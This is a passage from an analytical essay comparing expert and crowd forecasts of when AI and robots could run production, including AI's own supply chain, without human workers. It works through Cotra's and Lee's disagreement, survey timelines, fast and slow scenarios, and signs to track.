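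Much of the gap between their dates therefore comes from disagreement about whether such a trend has already started. If today's humanoids count, and output doubles every year from 16,000 in 2025, makers will be producing about 8 million a year by 2034, in time for Cotra's date. Otherwise, there is no trend to extrapolate yet. Cotra leans towards counting them because she thinks the main thing they lack is good control. Lee thinks they also need better hands and much greater durability.

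Cotra and Lee also disagree about whether general-purpose robots will take over the last few percent of the work from people, and about how quickly very intelligent AI could invent something like microscopic replicators.

Clara Collier asked what evidence from the next two or three years would change their minds. Cotra said she would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely or if machines failed to take over more of AI's supply chain. She would also like to know whether $100 million would buy a great robot hand. If it would, the obstacle is a lack of customers rather than knowledge.

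Lee would forecast an earlier date if humanoids became cheaper, more numerous and easier to repair faster than he expected. If companies could replace workers with them in a growing share of jobs, he could imagine that share reaching 100 percent after a decade or so. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still built few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

Makers shipped more than twice as many humanoid robots in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. By Lee's test, this supports Cotra's view, but only weakly, because few of these robots do industrial work.

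### What other forecasts date

Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and led the work on *AI 2027*, expects faster change than Cotra does. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that his median date for artificial general intelligence was 2029, though he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a long plateau. He thinks superintelligent AI would then build a robot economy within months, expanding about five times as fast as American industry did in the Second World War. At that pace, a four-year effort like the wartime synthetic rubber programme would take about ten months.

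Kokotajlo's "months" refer to the start of a robot economy, in which AI systems would still pay and direct millions of human workers. He gives no separate date for fully automated production, which would come later.

Like Lee, Kokotajlo compares robots to aircraft, which still cannot repair themselves as birds do, but he expects people to keep only niche advantages over robots. These advantages would not prevent a large robot economy, but they could keep it from becoming completely independent of people unless engineers redesigned production to avoid the tasks that robots do badly.

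#### Cognitive work

The most common forecasts are about cognitive work and give no date for robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thinks it is 80 percent likely to arrive before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

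Other researchers expect a great deal of progress much sooner. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on thousands of text-based tasks. The researchers project that if recent trends continue, AI will complete most such tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Anthropic's staff see new systems early, but they also do the kind of work AI does best.

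#### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about all human work, including physical work. It asked some questions about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others about when they could do every occupation. These are the dates by which the researchers thought each was 50 percent likely:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
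|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The task dates and the latest occupation date come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and the earlier occupation dates come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. The 2024 survey had 1,580 after exclusions, but only about 10 percent of the researchers invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample included too few people from the leading AI companies.

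An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in the latest survey it is 56 years later. The review attributes the later date partly to the time needed for deployment, but AI Impacts asked about feasibility, not adoption. AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. Its paper *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a range instead of a single median. Using earlier answers to both questions, the paper gives a 20 percent chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

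Even after full automation in this sense, AI could still depend on humans, because machines might be able to do every job decades before anyone built enough of them to run the mines and chip factories. Nobody appears to have surveyed experts on when there would be enough.

Economists seem to expect people to keep working for a long time. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports a survey in which they made forecasts assuming rapid progress in AI. The median economist still expected 55 percent of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. This is only indirect evidence about AI's dependence on humans, because people could have jobs in schools and restaurants while machines ran the chip industry alone.

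#### Robots that build things

In April 2026, Epoch AI launched a series of robotics questions with the forecasting site Metaculus. By mid-October, forecasters expected commercially available robots to be able to assemble IKEA furniture by November 2029 and a personal computer by February 2030. They expected general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house by August 2032. Each estimate came from only 16 to 32 people.

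These dates depend on a lot of progress. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) placed furniture assembly in the lowest of five stages of development. In the best demonstration they found, a robot positioned wooden planks and a person drove all the screws. No one had tried to have a robot connect all the cables inside a computer case, although some robots could plug cables into sockets that were easy to reach.

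Even if robots could do these tasks, most of AI's dependence on humans would remain, because a robot that assembles a computer starts with a finished processor.

Other forecasts cover robot production. Bank of America expects makers to ship 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The shipment figure doesn't show how much AI would still depend on humans, because the robots could do a lot of work for AI or be used mostly to entertain shoppers.

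### Assembling a forecast from its parts

Forecasting when AI would stop depending on humans requires estimating when AI will match people at cognitive work, how much longer it will take to develop robots that can do the physical work, and how long it will take to build enough robots and industry. The last two estimates add up to the period of dependence. The following cases are illustrations, not predictions.

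The fast case uses Kokotajlo's date of 2029. It allows one year for robots, assuming better control makes existing designs good enough, and then three years for construction, as in Denain and Rivière's scenario of a surge in demand.

The slow case follows Lee. Cognitive automation arrives in 2036, and Lee would not be surprised if it came within ten years. Construction takes fifteen years, the middle of his range for getting from a working prototype to mass production. He gave no figure for the wait before the prototype, but it would have to be about 25 years to reach his median of 2076.

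| | Fast case | Slow case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI matches people at cognitive work | 2029 | 2036 | 7 years |
| Further wait for capable robots | 1 year | 25 years | 24 years |
| Time to build robots and industry | 3 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| AI no longer needs people | 2033 | 2076 | 43 years |
| Period of dependence | 4 years | 40 years | 36 years |

The wait for capable robots accounts for more than half of the difference. If the fast case had the slow case's wait, independence would come in 2057 instead of 2033. Substituting only the slow case's construction time would move it to 2045, and substituting only its date for cognitive automation would move it to 2040. Starting the slow case from the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 would delay independence to 2090, but AI would still depend on people for 40 years.

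Adding the parts together assumes that each begins when the last one ends. They could overlap, and Cotra's forecast relies on companies automating physical work and software at the same time. If good robots arrived before AI could match people at everything else, waiting for robots would add no further delay. Very capable AI might also design better robots quickly, or find a biological or molecular route that didn't need robots.

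The fast case's timeline for chips is optimistic, because a single new plant can take three years to reach full production. To meet it, robots would probably have to take over existing plants while the workers there could still teach AI systems what they know.

Cotra's forecast requires all three parts to go fairly well by 2036. If they were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of finishing in time, there would be about a 51 percent chance that all three did. She could be less confident about each part and still reach the same overall probability, because a big advance in AI would probably speed up all three.

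### How similar forecasts have turned out

Market researchers have badly underestimated how many humanoids companies would make. In October 2024, ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* (2024) projected shipments of 1,000 in 2025, about a sixteenth of the number Epoch AI later estimated were made. The baseline forecast in RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) was just over 40,000 a year by 2032, but makers shipped almost that many in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America may have overcorrected by forecasting shipments of 90,000 for 2026.

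People have more often been too optimistic than too pessimistic about how soon robots would be useful. Lee's early article on Starship's delivery robots is one example, and Yudkowsky's 2010 date for molecular nanotechnology is similar.

Forecast dates for AI's cognitive abilities have generally moved earlier. In 2016, AI researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, they expected this by 2042. Kokotajlo is an exception because, according to Rodriguez, he moved his median later, from 2027 to 2029, after publishing *AI 2027*.

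If both patterns continued, AI would match people at cognitive work sooner than most experts expect, but robot bodies would arrive later than roboticists hope. The longer period of dependence would favour Lee's side of the argument, though not a figure as high as forty years. However, the past is an imperfect guide because the engineers who built those late robots did not have help from human-level AI, which Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts both rely on.

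Crowd forecasts have been unstable. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024) showed a 33 percent chance of success by the end of 2027, but by June 2025 the median had fallen to 10 percent. In the other direction, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* showed August 2030 in June 2026, then moved six months earlier over the next four months. Forecasts that change this quickly are useful for following opinion but deserve little weight as dates. The ten-year and fifty-year estimates also deserve little weight on their own, since each depends mainly on an untested judgement about robot bodies.

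### Signs to track

Cotra and Lee proposed several measurements that could narrow the disagreement. Some already have data, though little of it concerns AI's own supply chain.

| Sign | Data so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of robot hands | Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time on a set of household test tasks | A common test, repeated every year |
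| Hours between failures | Makers of fixed factory arms claim tens of thousands | Public figures for humanoids |
| Robots produced | About 16,000 humanoids in 2025; over 38,000 shipped in nine months of 2026 | How many do a worker's job for months at a time |
| Cost | Parts for a Chinese humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025 | The cost of repairs over a robot's life |
| Chip, power and mining work done without people | Scattered examples of automated plants | A count of tasks for the whole chain |

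If Rivière and Denain assessed the same tasks each year, their stages could supply something like the graph of improving robot hands that Cotra wants. Their most useful measure may be whether a robot can handle objects and places it has not trained on. Warehouse robots already pick items with over 99 percent reliability, according to roboticists they interviewed, but companies design those warehouses around the robots. A robot repairing a damaged power line would not have surroundings designed for it.

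Data on hours between failures would be the easiest gap to fill, because manufacturers and their customers presumably keep such records already. The map of human work that Cotra wants would be harder to make, because someone would have to visit mines, power stations and chip plants and list every job.
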